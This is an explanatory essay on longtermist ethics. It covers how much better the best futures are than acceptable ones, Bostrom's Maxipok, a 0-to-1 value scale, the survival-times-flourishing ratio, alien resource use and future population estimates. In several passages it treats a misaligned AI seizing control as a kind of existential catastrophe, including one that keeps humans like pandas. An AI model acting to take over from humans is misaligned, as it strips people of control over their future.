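# Estimating how much better the best long-run futures are than acceptable ones, and what expert surveys contribute

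## What is being compared, and on what scale

Research on humanity's long-run future draws on moral philosophy and forecasting, and most of it concerns how likely extinction is and what would make it less likely. Newer work examines how good the future would be if people do survive, and in particular how much better the best futures are than merely acceptable ones. The simplest way to start is to compare four futures and look at the gaps between them.

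The comparison covers four futures. In the first, humanity goes extinct. In the second, the world carries on roughly as it is, with its present mix of comfort, poverty, freedom and war, for a very long time. The third is "common-sense utopia", an example from Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. The fourth is the best future that humanity could feasibly reach, which nobody can describe in any detail.

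*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) suggests that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from common-sense utopia to the best feasible futures. Its chart of the four places the present-day future and common-sense utopia close together near the bottom, with a large gap above them. On the chart, the present-day future lasts as long as common-sense utopia, to keep the comparison fair, and includes only human lives. Leaving out animals matters because Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. With animals included, today's world might belong at zero or below.

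If MacAskill is right about the gaps, a civilisation could avoid every disaster, become rich, free and peaceful, and still achieve only a small fraction of the value available to it.

### Where the question came from

The question grew out of an argument about how fast to develop technology. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that very advanced technology could sustain an enormous number of happy people across the accessible universe, so every year of delay in developing it means fewer lives worth living. He concluded that standard utilitarians should still put safety ahead of speed, because a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of a future that could last billions of years, while a catastrophe would lose nearly all of it.

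Bostrom had stated the rule that goes with this conclusion a year earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He called it Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He restated it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) and estimated how many lives are at stake. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 lives of normal length lie ahead. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point then has an expected value of at least a hundred million lives. This conservative estimate excludes space settlement and minds that run on computers.

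Bostrom offered Maxipok both times only as a rule of thumb, and in 2002 he called it "a kind of satisficing rule", one that looks for good enough instead of best. The problem is that Maxipok only separates futures that are OK from those that are not. Its goal is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, and a given chance of common-sense utopia adds as much to that probability as the same chance of the best feasible future.

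Bostrom knew that this was a simplification. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which argues against Maxipok, quotes him as writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the optimal track over time. If they would, we lose almost nothing by ignoring the differences among acceptable futures. Otherwise, those differences could be a large part of what is at stake, and we need to measure them.

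### A scale from 0 to 1

Moorhouse and MacAskill fix two points on their scale. Extinction, which they define as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor, has a value of 0. A best feasible future has a value of 1. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of possible futures, ranked from worst to best and weighted by a well-informed estimate of how likely each is, so the chance of a future better than this is one in ten thousand. Humanity therefore has a real but slim chance of reaching the top of the scale, which may fall well short of the best future that physics permits.

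A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so going from 0.45 to 0.55 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.10 to 0.20. The scale continues below zero because some futures could be worse than extinction.

Fixing the ends is the easy part. The numbers in between get their meaning from gambles. Take some future *X*, and suppose the choice is between having *X* for certain and taking a 50–50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. If the gamble is better, *X* is worth less than 0.5. If the certainty is better, *X* is worth more than 0.5. More generally, find the probability *p* at which the following two options are equally good:

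- *X* for certain
- a best feasible future with probability *p*, and extinction with probability 1 − *p*

The expected value of the gamble is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which equals *p*, so the value of *X* is *p*.

The test gives common-sense utopia very different values under different moral views. The value is 0.8 if the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of the best future is at least 80%, and 0.0001 if a chance of one in ten thousand is enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the first figure for views with an upper limit on value and the second for a view without one. Both figures are illustrative, and 0.0001 stands for any very small positive number.

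Defining value this way makes it harder to make extreme claims lightly. Anyone who says that a civilisation spread across the galaxies would be a thousand times better than common-sense utopia must accept a risk of extinction of nearly 99.9% for a chance at the larger civilisation. Forethought concedes that, by common-sense intuition, no possible future is good enough to justify that trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill come to believe that most surviving futures do fall far short, but they say that this is not intuitively obvious to them either, given how they define value.

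Some of the resistance to the gamble may come from horror at the deaths of everyone now alive, which people imagine when they think of near-term extinction. That horror is separate from the value of the long-run future. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a shorter presentation of the same argument, places the extinction a few hundred years away, so that it kills no one alive today. Many people still find the gamble reckless, so horror at those deaths cannot account for all of the resistance.

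Low numbers on this scale are also easy to misread. A value of 0.0001 means that a future falls far short of the best one, not that it is barren or miserable. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that many futures that are worse than the gamble would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms", and Moorhouse has worried that scoring futures as shares of the best can make the low ones seem hollow. Common-sense utopia contains the same hundred billion happy people whether a theory scores it at 0.8 or at 0.0001. Its joy and discovery would be real, and would far exceed anything in human history so far.

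### Which moral views the scale fits

The gambles produce a consistent set of numbers only for moral views that rank uncertain prospects in an orderly way. Moorhouse and MacAskill take their conditions from the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, on which expected utility theory rests:

- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, then *A* is better than *C*.
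- **Continuity.** If *B* lies between *A* and *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two prospects does not change which of them is better.

For any view that meets all four conditions, there is a value function whose expected value gives the same ranking as the view. The function's zero point and unit can be chosen freely, as with temperature scales, so Moorhouse and MacAskill can set extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1.

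Several familiar positions violate these conditions. Someone may think that a small, devout, traditional society and a vast, inventive, secular one are valuable in ways that can't be ranked, which violates completeness. Someone else may think that no improvement on an already good future is worth even a slight chance of extinction. This violates continuity, because no *p* below 1 makes the gamble acceptable.

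Risk aversion is the most awkward case because the scale can seem to work when it doesn't. Richard Pettigrew, in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, discusses decision theories that permit a person to prefer a modest sure gain to a 50–50 gamble between 100 units and none, even when the gamble has greater expected utility. Such a person could judge the best feasible future to be ten times as good as common-sense utopia and still turn down the 50–50 gamble. Her refusal would depend on how much risk she tolerates as well as how good she thinks the two futures are, so we could not infer her view of the futures from the refusal alone.

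These exclusions matter because many thoughtful people believe that some goods can't be compared, or dislike risk for its own sake. For them, a statement like "this future is worth 0.1" has no clear meaning.

The conditions do not include consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its outcomes. A moral view can rank every outcome and still forbid lying or killing to bring about the best one. MacAskill adds that people have special obligations to those alive today, which generally favour work on survival. He does not assume moral realism either. An anti-realist can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences she would have after ideal reflection, without changing the arithmetic.

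### Two ratios that are easy to confuse

"How much better are the best futures?" can be a question about two different quantities. One is the value ratio, which is the value of a best feasible future divided by the value of a particular acceptable future. On a scale where a best feasible future is worth 1, the ratio for common-sense utopia is 1.25 if that utopia is worth 0.8, and 10,000 if it is worth 0.0001.

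The scale ratio compares two problems rather than two futures. The expected value of the future is *S* × *F*, where *S* is the chance of surviving this century and *F* is the expected value of the future given survival. The scale ratio is the gain from raising *F* to 1 divided by the gain from raising *S* to 1. In MacAskill's main illustration, *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1. Perfecting the surviving futures would add 0.72 and guaranteeing survival would add 0.02, so the scale ratio is 36.

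Either ratio can change while the other stays the same. If every surviving future is worth exactly 0.1, the value ratio is 10. The scale ratio is then 36 when *S* is 0.8 but only 9 when *S* is 0.5, although the futures themselves are no better or worse. Alternatively, *S* could stay at 0.8 while one surviving future in ten is a best feasible one and the other nine are common-sense utopias worth 0.0001 each. *F* is still about 0.1 and the scale ratio is still about 36, but the value ratio for a typical surviving future is now 10,000. The scale ratio alone therefore doesn't show how far an ordinary good future falls short of the best. It also doesn't account for how hard either problem is to solve.

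### Extinction and existential catastrophe

In this literature, surviving means avoiding an existential catastrophe, and Forethought describes extinction as neither necessary nor sufficient for one. A permanent global totalitarian regime would qualify even with billions of people still alive. So would a future in which a misaligned AI takes control and creates almost nothing of value, but keeps some humans around as humans have kept giant pandas. Conversely, Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so if *Homo sapiens* gave way to descendants so altered that they were a different species, this need not be a catastrophe in any sense and might be very desirable.

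The wider definition affects the numbers. In a discussion of his post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill explained that the 20% chance of failure in his illustration (a little above his own estimate) covers getting locked into any future of near-zero value, including extinction. It is therefore broader than an estimate of extinction risk alone.

There is less agreement on how bad a surviving future must be to count as a catastrophe. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) requires a near-total loss of value. Bostrom's definition is broader. One of his four classes of existential risk is "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but irremediably achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. Unlike human extinction and permanent stagnation, this class requires a judgement about value. His examples include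 a rich civilisation of machines that lack consciousness and a vast population of minds "far less happy than they could have been". A future stuck at 0.05 might well be a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but a disappointing form of survival under Forethought's.

Read literally, the near-zero definition counts common-sense utopia as an existential catastrophe on a view that puts its value at 0.0001, because that is near zero. MacAskill clearly means common-sense utopia to count as survival, but the definition gives no cutoff for "near-zero".

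The choice of definition changes the scale ratio. His illustration sets *S* at 0.8 and *F* at 0.1. If half of the surviving futures by probability are worth almost nothing and the other half are worth 0.2, then counting the nearly worthless half as catastrophes lowers *S* to 0.4 and raises *F* to 0.2. The expected value of the future stays at 0.08, but the scale ratio falls from 36 to less than 3.

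## Combining the chance of survival with the value of surviving

The scale ratio of 36 is based on the formula *S* × *F*, which MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell derive in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), the technical companion to the Better Futures essays. Some of the derivation's assumptions affect the ratio.

### From expected value to *S* × *F*

MacAskill and Trammell define the value of a future as how much better or worse the universe is because intelligent life arose on Earth. They assume that an action's expected value is the sum of the value that arises before 2100 and the value that arises afterwards. They then set aside the years before 2100. On a longtermist view, nearly all the value at stake lies in the far future, so the best action overall must also be close to the best for the far future.

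Next they split the future by whether humanity survives this century:

EV(future) = P(survive) × EV(future if we survive) + P(fail) × EV(future if we fail)

At this stage, failing means that something happens by 2100 to lock us into a future worth 0, so everything after the plus sign is 0.

Getting to 2100 doesn't guarantee a long future, so they split again by whether humanity goes on to last for a very long time, such as a billion years. Call the chance of that *q*, given that we reach 2100. A civilisation that gets past 2100 but dies out early achieves almost nothing compared with one that lasts a billion years, so they count its value as roughly 0 too. That leaves

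EV(future) ≈ *S* × *q* × *F*

where *F* is the expected value of a future in which humanity survives this century and the long stretch after it.

The last step removes *q*. MacAskill and Trammell assume that we cannot affect it, and that it is the same for every action we compare. Multiplying the value of every option by the same constant does not change their ranking, so we can divide by *q* and get *S* × *F*. They also assume that *F* is positive. If surviving futures were bad on average, raising *S* would do harm.

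In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, a commenter, JackM, objected that surviving one century isn't enough, because humanity needs a lasting reduction in risk. MacAskill replied that later risk lowers the value of work on survival and work on flourishing by the same proportion. If *q* is 0.5, the gain from guaranteed survival falls from 0.02 to 0.01 and the gain from perfect flourishing falls from 0.72 to 0.36, so the ratio is still 36.

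The assumption that we can't affect *q* is less secure. Forethought admits that it isn't strictly true but expects that relaxing it would strengthen the case for flourishing, because the actions that protect humanity in later centuries look more like work on flourishing. MacAskill's example is making human decision-making wiser. Another commenter, Arepo, pointed out that settling other planets could also protect humanity for a very long time, and this doesn't look much like work on flourishing. That objection is reasonable because a self-sufficient settlement would raise *q* even if the people in it were no wiser than we are.

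Ignoring civilisations that die out early is safe only if the risk of dying out eventually falls. If it stayed at 20% in every century, humanity would survive only four centuries on average, and nearly all the expected value would lie in futures that the derivation counts as worthless. MacAskill thinks this scenario is unlikely. He quotes Carl Shulman, who argues that the risk could approach zero within a few centuries as civilisation gains cheap defences against pathogens, settlements in space and reliable ways to enforce treaties. Shulman puts the chance of reaching such a robust state at more than 50%.

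*Existential risk, and an alternative framework* discusses another way to break down the value of humanity's future, as its average value over time multiplied by how long it lasts. Duration plausibly has two likely outcomes, extinction within the next thousand years or survival for billions, while average value could fall anywhere between the worst and best possible. This helps explain why a single probability can reasonably summarize survival, while the quality of the future needs an average over many possible values.

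### What counts as not surviving

A value of exactly 0 is too strict a test for failure to survive. On many moral views, a future under a misaligned AI would be worth slightly more or less than nothing, so humanity would technically have survived. Almost all current longtermist work, including work to prevent AI takeover, would then count as work on flourishing. Forethought therefore uses a looser definition, under which humanity fails to survive if something this century essentially guarantees a future with a value within 0.001 of 0 on the scale from 0 to 1.

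Treating these futures as worth 0 introduces very little error. If the chance of failure is 20%, they can add at most 0.0002 to the expected value of the future, compared with 0.08 from the futures in which we survive.

The cutoff makes "near-zero" precise, but on a theory that values common-sense utopia at 0.0001, reaching that utopia still counts as a failure to survive. Someone who holds that theory must either use a much lower *S* than estimates of extinction and AI takeover suggest, or move the cutoff.

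AI takeovers and human coups can count as either survival or failure to survive, depending on the value of the future that follows. A takeover by an AI that creates nothing of value is a failure to survive, but a takeover that leads to a future worth 0.02 is a poor form of survival. A permanent dictatorship counts as survival if its value is 0.005, but not if it is 0.0005. Futures with astronomical amounts of suffering also count as survival, because their value is far below −0.001, and they reduce *F*.

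Forethought concedes this sorting can be unintuitive, but found no better one. The obvious alternative is to separate futures that humans control from those they don't. MacAskill and Trammell think this boundary is very blurry, that a future outside human control could have substantial value, and that some people should be trying to make such futures better.

William Kiely ran into the same problem in *Discussion Thread*, a page from an online debate in March 2025. He complained that a footnote had changed the meaning of the statement he was voting on. Under the footnote, an AI takeover that killed all biological humans wouldn't count as extinction as long as the AI continued to exist. He ignored the footnote when he voted. Toby Tremlett replied that he might edit it to make clear that worlds with morally valuable digital minds don't count as extinction.

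Because of the cutoff, a tiny improvement can also change the scale ratio a lot. Suppose that *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, and that half of the 20% chance of failure comes from AI takeovers worth 0. Researchers find a way to make those takeovers worth 0.02. The expected value of the future rises only from 0.08 to 0.082. But the takeovers now count as survival, so *S* rises to 0.9, *F* falls to about 0.091, and the scale ratio rises from 36 to about 90.

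### Working out the ratio

With *S* at 0.8 and *F* at 0.1, the expected value of the future is 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 0.10 (1 × 0.1), and making every surviving future a best feasible one would raise it to 0.80 (0.8 × 1). These gains of 0.02 and 0.72 give the ratio of 36. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, points out that a small improvement in *F* can add as much expected value as guaranteeing survival. Raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 is enough, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10.

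In general, perfecting the surviving futures gains *S* × (1 − *F*) and guaranteeing survival gains (1 − *S*) × *F*. Dividing one by the other gives

scale ratio = *S*/(1 − *S*) × (1 − *F*)/*F*

If we treat *F* as though it were the probability of a best feasible future, the ratio is therefore the odds of surviving multiplied by the odds against such a future. In the example, these odds are 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the ratio is 4 × 9 = 36.

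This form of the formula shows how sensitive the ratio is when *S* is close to 0 or 1. Raising *S* from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the odds of surviving, from 4 to 9, and raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles them, from 49 to 99. So people who agree that survival is very likely can get very different ratios if their estimates differ by a single percentage point.

The formula also shows that flourishing is the larger problem exactly when *S* is greater than *F*. Seth Herd, another commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, thought the argument needed the chance of disaster to be below 10%, which he considered far too optimistic. Ben West replied that MacAskill was claiming only that we are closer to the ceiling on survival than to the ceiling on flourishing. If *F* is 0.1, that is true as long as the chance of survival is above 10%. MacAskill accepts that the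 argument fails for people who think doom is very likely. At *S* = 0.05 and *F* = 0.1, for example, the scale ratio is about 0.5, so survival is the larger problem.

The table adds MacAskill's main illustration to the three pairs of values that Forethought uses to mark out a reasonable range.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Scale ratio | Ratio per percentage point |
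|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 | 99 |

The ratios of 361 and 9,801 are the squares of 19 and 99 because *F* happens to equal 1 − *S* in both cases, which makes the two odds equal. A ratio in the thousands requires both great optimism about survival and great pessimism about what follows. The ratio is only 99 if *S* is 0.99 but *F* is 0.5, and about 184 if *F* is 0.01 but *S* is 0.65. Forethought leans towards the higher end of its range and, allowing for uncertainty, puts the ratio on the order of 100.

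The last row of the supplement's table of proportional gains has an error. For *S* = 0.99 and *F* = 0.01, it lists gains of 0.0001 and 0.9801 from reducing each problem by 1%, but those are the gains from solving each problem completely. The correct gains are 0.000001 and 0.009801. Because both printed figures are 100 times too large, the ratio between them, 9,801, is still correct.

### Percentage points or proportions

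The scale ratio compares the gains from solving the same share of two problems. In the main example, a 1% cut in the risk of not surviving raises *S* from 0.8 to 0.802 and adds 0.0002 to the expected value. A 1% cut in the value lost to poor futures raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.109 and adds 0.0072, 36 times as much. Forethought prefers this comparison because it matches Owen Cotton-Barratt's version of the "scale, neglectedness, tractability" framework, a common method for choosing which problems to work on.

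We could instead compare equal gains in percentage points. Raising *S* from 0.80 to 0.81 adds 0.001, and raising *F* from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.008, so the gain from flourishing is only 8 times as large. This ratio is *S* divided by *F*. The proportional ratio is higher because *F* has 4.5 times as much room to improve as *S*, and 1% of a larger shortfall is a larger change.

We should use 36 if a given budget would remove 1% of whichever problem we spend it on, and 8 if it would raise either *S* or *F* by one percentage point. The choice matters much more at the top of Forethought's range, where the figures are 9,801 and 99. Which figure to use depends on how hard each problem is to work on, which the formula doesn't measure.

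Some actions change both factors at once. Forethought shows how to divide up the effect of such an action in *Beyond Existential Risk*:

- **Existential impact** is the change in the chance of survival multiplied by the original value of surviving.
- **Trajectory impact** is the new chance of survival multiplied by the change in the value of surviving.

An action's total effect is exactly the sum of its existential impact and its trajectory impact. In Forethought's example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make the surviving future 5% worse by locking in more authoritarian control. If the original future is worth one unit given survival, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. The world government therefore makes things worse by 0.04 units, although someone following Maxipok would choose it.

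### Worlds that needed saving

So far, the calculation has assumed that if we prevent a catastrophe, the resulting future would be about as good as any other surviving future. Trammell questioned this in 2018, and MacAskill uses his argument to support work on flourishing. The catastrophes we can prevent are mostly in worlds where the risk is high. Those worlds are probably badly coordinated or badly governed in other ways too, so we should expect their futures to be less good even if they survive.

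Forethought illustrates the point with two equally likely states of the world:

| State | Risk of existential catastrophe | Value of the future given survival |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run | 2% | 19% |
| Badly-run | 38% | 1% |

Initially, the average risk is 20% and the average value is 10%. Suppose we then learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our intervention. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the world is badly run rises from 50% to (0.38 × 0.5)/0.20, or 95%. The expected value of the future we saved is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe was worth only about a fifth of what the 10% average suggested.

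In this example, the expected value of the future is 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.01, which is 0.0962. Ending all the risk would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.0038. Perfecting the surviving futures would raise it to 0.80, a gain of about 0.704. The scale ratio is therefore about 185, compared with 36 when we combined the averages.

The drop to 1.9% depends entirely on the link between high risk and low quality. An asteroid is as likely to strike a well-run world as a badly run one, so deflecting it would be little evidence of how well the world was run, and our estimate would stay near 10%. The link could also be stronger than in the example. Forethought notes that, on some moral views, the worlds we save might be so prone to threats and large-scale suffering that their expected value is negative. Preventing the catastrophe would then do harm even if surviving futures were good on average.

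Forethought also gives an opposing argument. Nobody knows the maximum capability an AI system could get from a given amount of computing power. If the limit is very high, AI systems may become dangerous quickly, which makes a takeover more likely. But the same computing power could also produce more value, so the best achievable future would be better. Someone who prevents a takeover is then more likely to be in one of these high-stakes worlds, and should expect more value from the future. Forethought thinks this effect is weaker than the one in the two-state example, because it is unclear how strong the links are, but acknowledges that this is debatable.

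In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, a commenter called Larks objected more broadly that competition between people, companies and countries has driven much of human progress, even though it also drives AI risk. A world under a single dominant power might therefore be safer but worse to live in. MacAskill doubted that we can learn much from history about a world with very advanced AI. He argued that liberal societies have done well partly because they are good at producing scientific and economic growth, and he expects that advantage to matter less once any society can have growth. He also said he felt torn between centralisation and decentralisation.

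Ben West added that his estimate of the risk depends mostly on technical questions, such as how hard it is to align an AI system with human aims, which seem largely unrelated to how good the future would be. MacAskill replied that if one person's work made the difference to survival, we would learn about more than technical difficulty. The problem was solvable, yet nobody else had solved it, which suggests a fairly dysfunctional world.

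Larks's objection has a large effect in the same example. Suppose the riskier state is the competitive one, with a 38% risk and a surviving future worth 19%, while the safer state has a 2% risk and a surviving future worth 1%. The expected value of a rescued future is then 18.1% instead of 1.9%, and the scale ratio is about 20 instead of 185. Flourishing is the larger problem in both cases, but the correction could raise or lower the ratio, and none of these arguments is backed by data on which is more likely.

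### If another civilisation would use the resources

The case for survival also depends on whether others would settle the accessible universe if humans went extinct. Another species on Earth could evolve intelligence and build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the planet becomes uninhabitable, or extraterrestrials could settle the space we would have settled. Forethought thinks that a new civilisation on Earth is more likely than not if only *Homo sapiens* dies out, and that the chance of alien settlement is perhaps about even if no intelligent life from Earth gets there.

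*S* depends partly on whether another intelligent species would evolve on Earth if humans died out. The model includes value from all Earth-originating intelligent life, so a pandemic that kills every human but spares other animals may not count as a failure to survive. If a successor species is more likely than not, and its future would be worth more than the near-zero cutoff, a 10% chance of such a pandemic lowers *S* by less than five percentage points.

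Aliens affect *F*, because some of what we achieve would replace what they would have achieved. Let *f* be the expected value of our future before we consider aliens, and let *f*\* be the value of a best feasible future. Let *A* be the fraction of our resources that aliens would use in our absence. Forethought assumes that the two civilisations would split the contested resources evenly and use them equally well in expectation, and that value grows in proportion to resources. Our presence then costs the aliens resources that would have produced *fA*/2. Subtracting this from both the expected future and the best one gives

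*F* = (*f* − *fA*/2)/(*f*\* − *fA*/2)

which is lower than *f*/*f*\*. If *f*\* is 1, *f* is 0.1 and *A* is 0.5, then *F* falls from 10% to about 7.7%. With *S* at 0.8, the gain from guaranteeing survival falls from 0.02 to 0.015. The gain from perfecting the surviving futures stays at 0.72, because the aliens' loss is the same however well we use our share. The scale ratio therefore rises from 36 to 48. Forethought's formula doesn't reduce our own holdings, although an even split would cost us half of the contested resources as well. Including that loss would bring *F* down to about 6.9%.

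The kind of catastrophe also matters, because a pandemic would leave the resources for someone else, while a misaligned AI could spread through space and keep them. If the AI displaced aliens who would have done something good, its effect on the universe would be very negative instead of near zero, so the takeover would technically count as survival. Forethought doesn't want to strengthen its case for flourishing by counting the prevention of AI takeover as flourishing. For this comparison, it therefore measures value from a baseline in which valueless, non-sentient AIs take over and spread, so those takeovers have a value of 0.

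One commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* argued for a much larger correction, on the grounds that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the resources we left behind. The argument relied on evidential decision theory, which treats our choices as evidence about what similar civilisations will do. Cutting the value of survival by 84% would reduce the gain of 0.02 to 0.0032 and raise the scale ratio to 225. The commenter doubted that the larger correction would change the overall conclusions much.

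A correction that large requires other civilisations to be common and to produce value. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* treats these as separate hypotheses, one that spacefaring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity joins them, and the other that humanity's civilisation would produce about as much value as theirs. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* warns that space settlement by another species, by extraterrestrials or by uncontrolled AI may be worse in expectation than settlement by humans or their descendants. If aliens would produce nothing of value, the correction disappears. But they could also use the resources better than we would. In the example with *A* at 0.5, if they would use them more than four times as well, *F* is negative and our survival makes the universe worse.

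## How far an ordinary good future could fall short of the best

A civilisation that survives could miss most of the available value by staying small, spending its resources on things that are good but not the best, or making one serious moral mistake while doing everything else well. Astronomers can estimate the loss from staying small fairly well. There is much less evidence on how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary ones, and the argument about single mistakes depends on a toy model.

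### A civilisation that stays small

Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could still affect 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, the most value achievable grows in proportion to the resources used, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, even though its people could be as happy, wise and free as anyone could be. The whole shortfall comes from the unused galaxies, so it disappears if value isn't linear.

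The expansion of the universe limits the number of galaxies we could reach. The expansion is accelerating, so galaxies beyond a certain distance are receding too fast for anything that leaves here today to catch them. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives this distance, for something travelling at the speed of light, as

R_max = ∫ dt / a(t) ≈ 16.6 billion light years

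The integral runs from today into the infinite future, and a(t) is the size of the universe relative to its size today. The philosopher Toby Ord named the region inside this distance the affectable universe. The distance ships can reach is proportional to their speed. At half the speed of light they could reach half as far, and a sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so it would contain about 2.5 billion galaxies.

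Counting stars gives a similar answer. *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić and colleagues, 2005) estimates that radio signals sent from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars, while Forethought uses a rounder figure of 10^22 accessible star systems. If the Milky Way has about 200 billion stars, its share is one part in 10 billion on the first estimate and one part in 50 billion on the second. The figure of 20 billion lies between them.

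The comparison assumes that nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use. It also assumes that humanity has at least a one in ten thousand chance of settling most of them, because the scale sets the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile. If the chance is lower, the best feasible future is smaller, and a civilisation confined to the Milky Way achieves a larger share of it.

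On a linear view, a common-sense utopia is worth far less than a future that fills the Milky Way. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat it as limited to our solar system, one of 10^22 star systems. Even if it used everything in the solar system as well as possible, its value would be only about 10^-22 of the best future's. Their illustration gives it a value of 0.0001, which is far higher.

### How many people could live

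Published estimates of future populations depend on much more than the number of galaxies. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry. The estimate for each scenario is how long civilisation lasts multiplied by the number of lives it could support per century.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Total future lives |
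|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

A Milky Way future with digital life, meaning conscious minds that run on computers, has 10^31 times as many lives as a future of biological people on Earth. Spreading biological people from Earth across the Milky Way accounts for a factor of 10^22, because civilisation lasts 10^7 times as long and supports 10^15 times as many lives per century. Digital life accounts for the other factor of 10^9, because digital minds could live in more kinds of places than biological people and turn energy into conscious life more efficiently. If each of the 20 billion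 reachable galaxies supported as many lives as the digital Milky Way, the total would be 2 × 10^55.

*Good v. Optimal Futures*, an earlier forum post, argues from gaps like these that if we maximise expected value, even a one in a trillion chance of a future full of simulated minds is better than the certainty of a galaxy full of biological humans. The post used Bostrom's population figures. With Greaves and MacAskill's figures for the Milky Way, the digital future has only a billion times as many lives, so its chance would have to be above one in a billion, a thousand times higher, to be better than the certainty. The same reasoning still applies, but the population estimates are uncertain enough to reverse its conclusion in a particular case.

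Estimates of how many future lives to *expect* are usually much lower than the largest scenarios. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, puts the expected number at about 10^30, or 10^28 for someone extremely pessimistic about expansion into space. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. They also test their arguments with 10^18 and with 10^14, which assumes no space settlement or digital minds. Bostrom's figures are harder to compare because, as Newberry points out, they are for how many people could exist, not how many to expect. He also assumes only a billion lives per century around each star, which is lower than almost all estimates of what Earth alone could support.

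The expected number of future lives depends heavily on the largest scenario that anyone takes seriously. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives by itself, which is a hundred times Newberry's total. An expected total of 10^30 also implies that the 10^45 lives in the last row have a probability of at most 10^-15. Newberry's estimate and the table are consistent only if humans are extraordinarily unlikely to fill the Milky Way or populations stay far below what it could support.

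These figures can stand in for value only if each life counts equally and value rises in proportion to the number of lives, as on the total view in population ethics, which adds up everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, only wellbeing above some positive threshold adds value, so the scenario with the most lives could be among the worst. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future of happy but very short-lived digital minds could be worse than nothing on this view, because each life might contain too little wellbeing to reach the threshold.

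### What a unit of resources buys

A civilisation could settle every reachable galaxy and still achieve little if it used them for the wrong things. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning a few uses of resources are far better than almost all others.

The argument starts from linear views, on which each large enough parcel of matter and energy adds to total value independently of the others. On these views, there must be a most efficient arrangement of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. The arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If only a small fraction of the likely uses of resources are more than half as efficient as this one, a civilisation must find almost exactly the right use to reach a mostly-great future.

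Mostly-great futures could be rare even if the value ratio is small. Suppose every use of resources except the very best is 40% as efficient as the best. A civilisation that misses the best use then can't reach a mostly-great future, but it still achieves 0.4 of the possible value, so the value ratio is only 2.5. A ratio in the thousands needs a much more extreme distribution of efficiency across uses.

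Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* tests that stronger claim, which it calls "Extremity of the Best". The claim is roughly that uses of resources close to the most efficient one produce, on average, over a thousand times as much value per unit as the other positive uses that future people are likely to choose.

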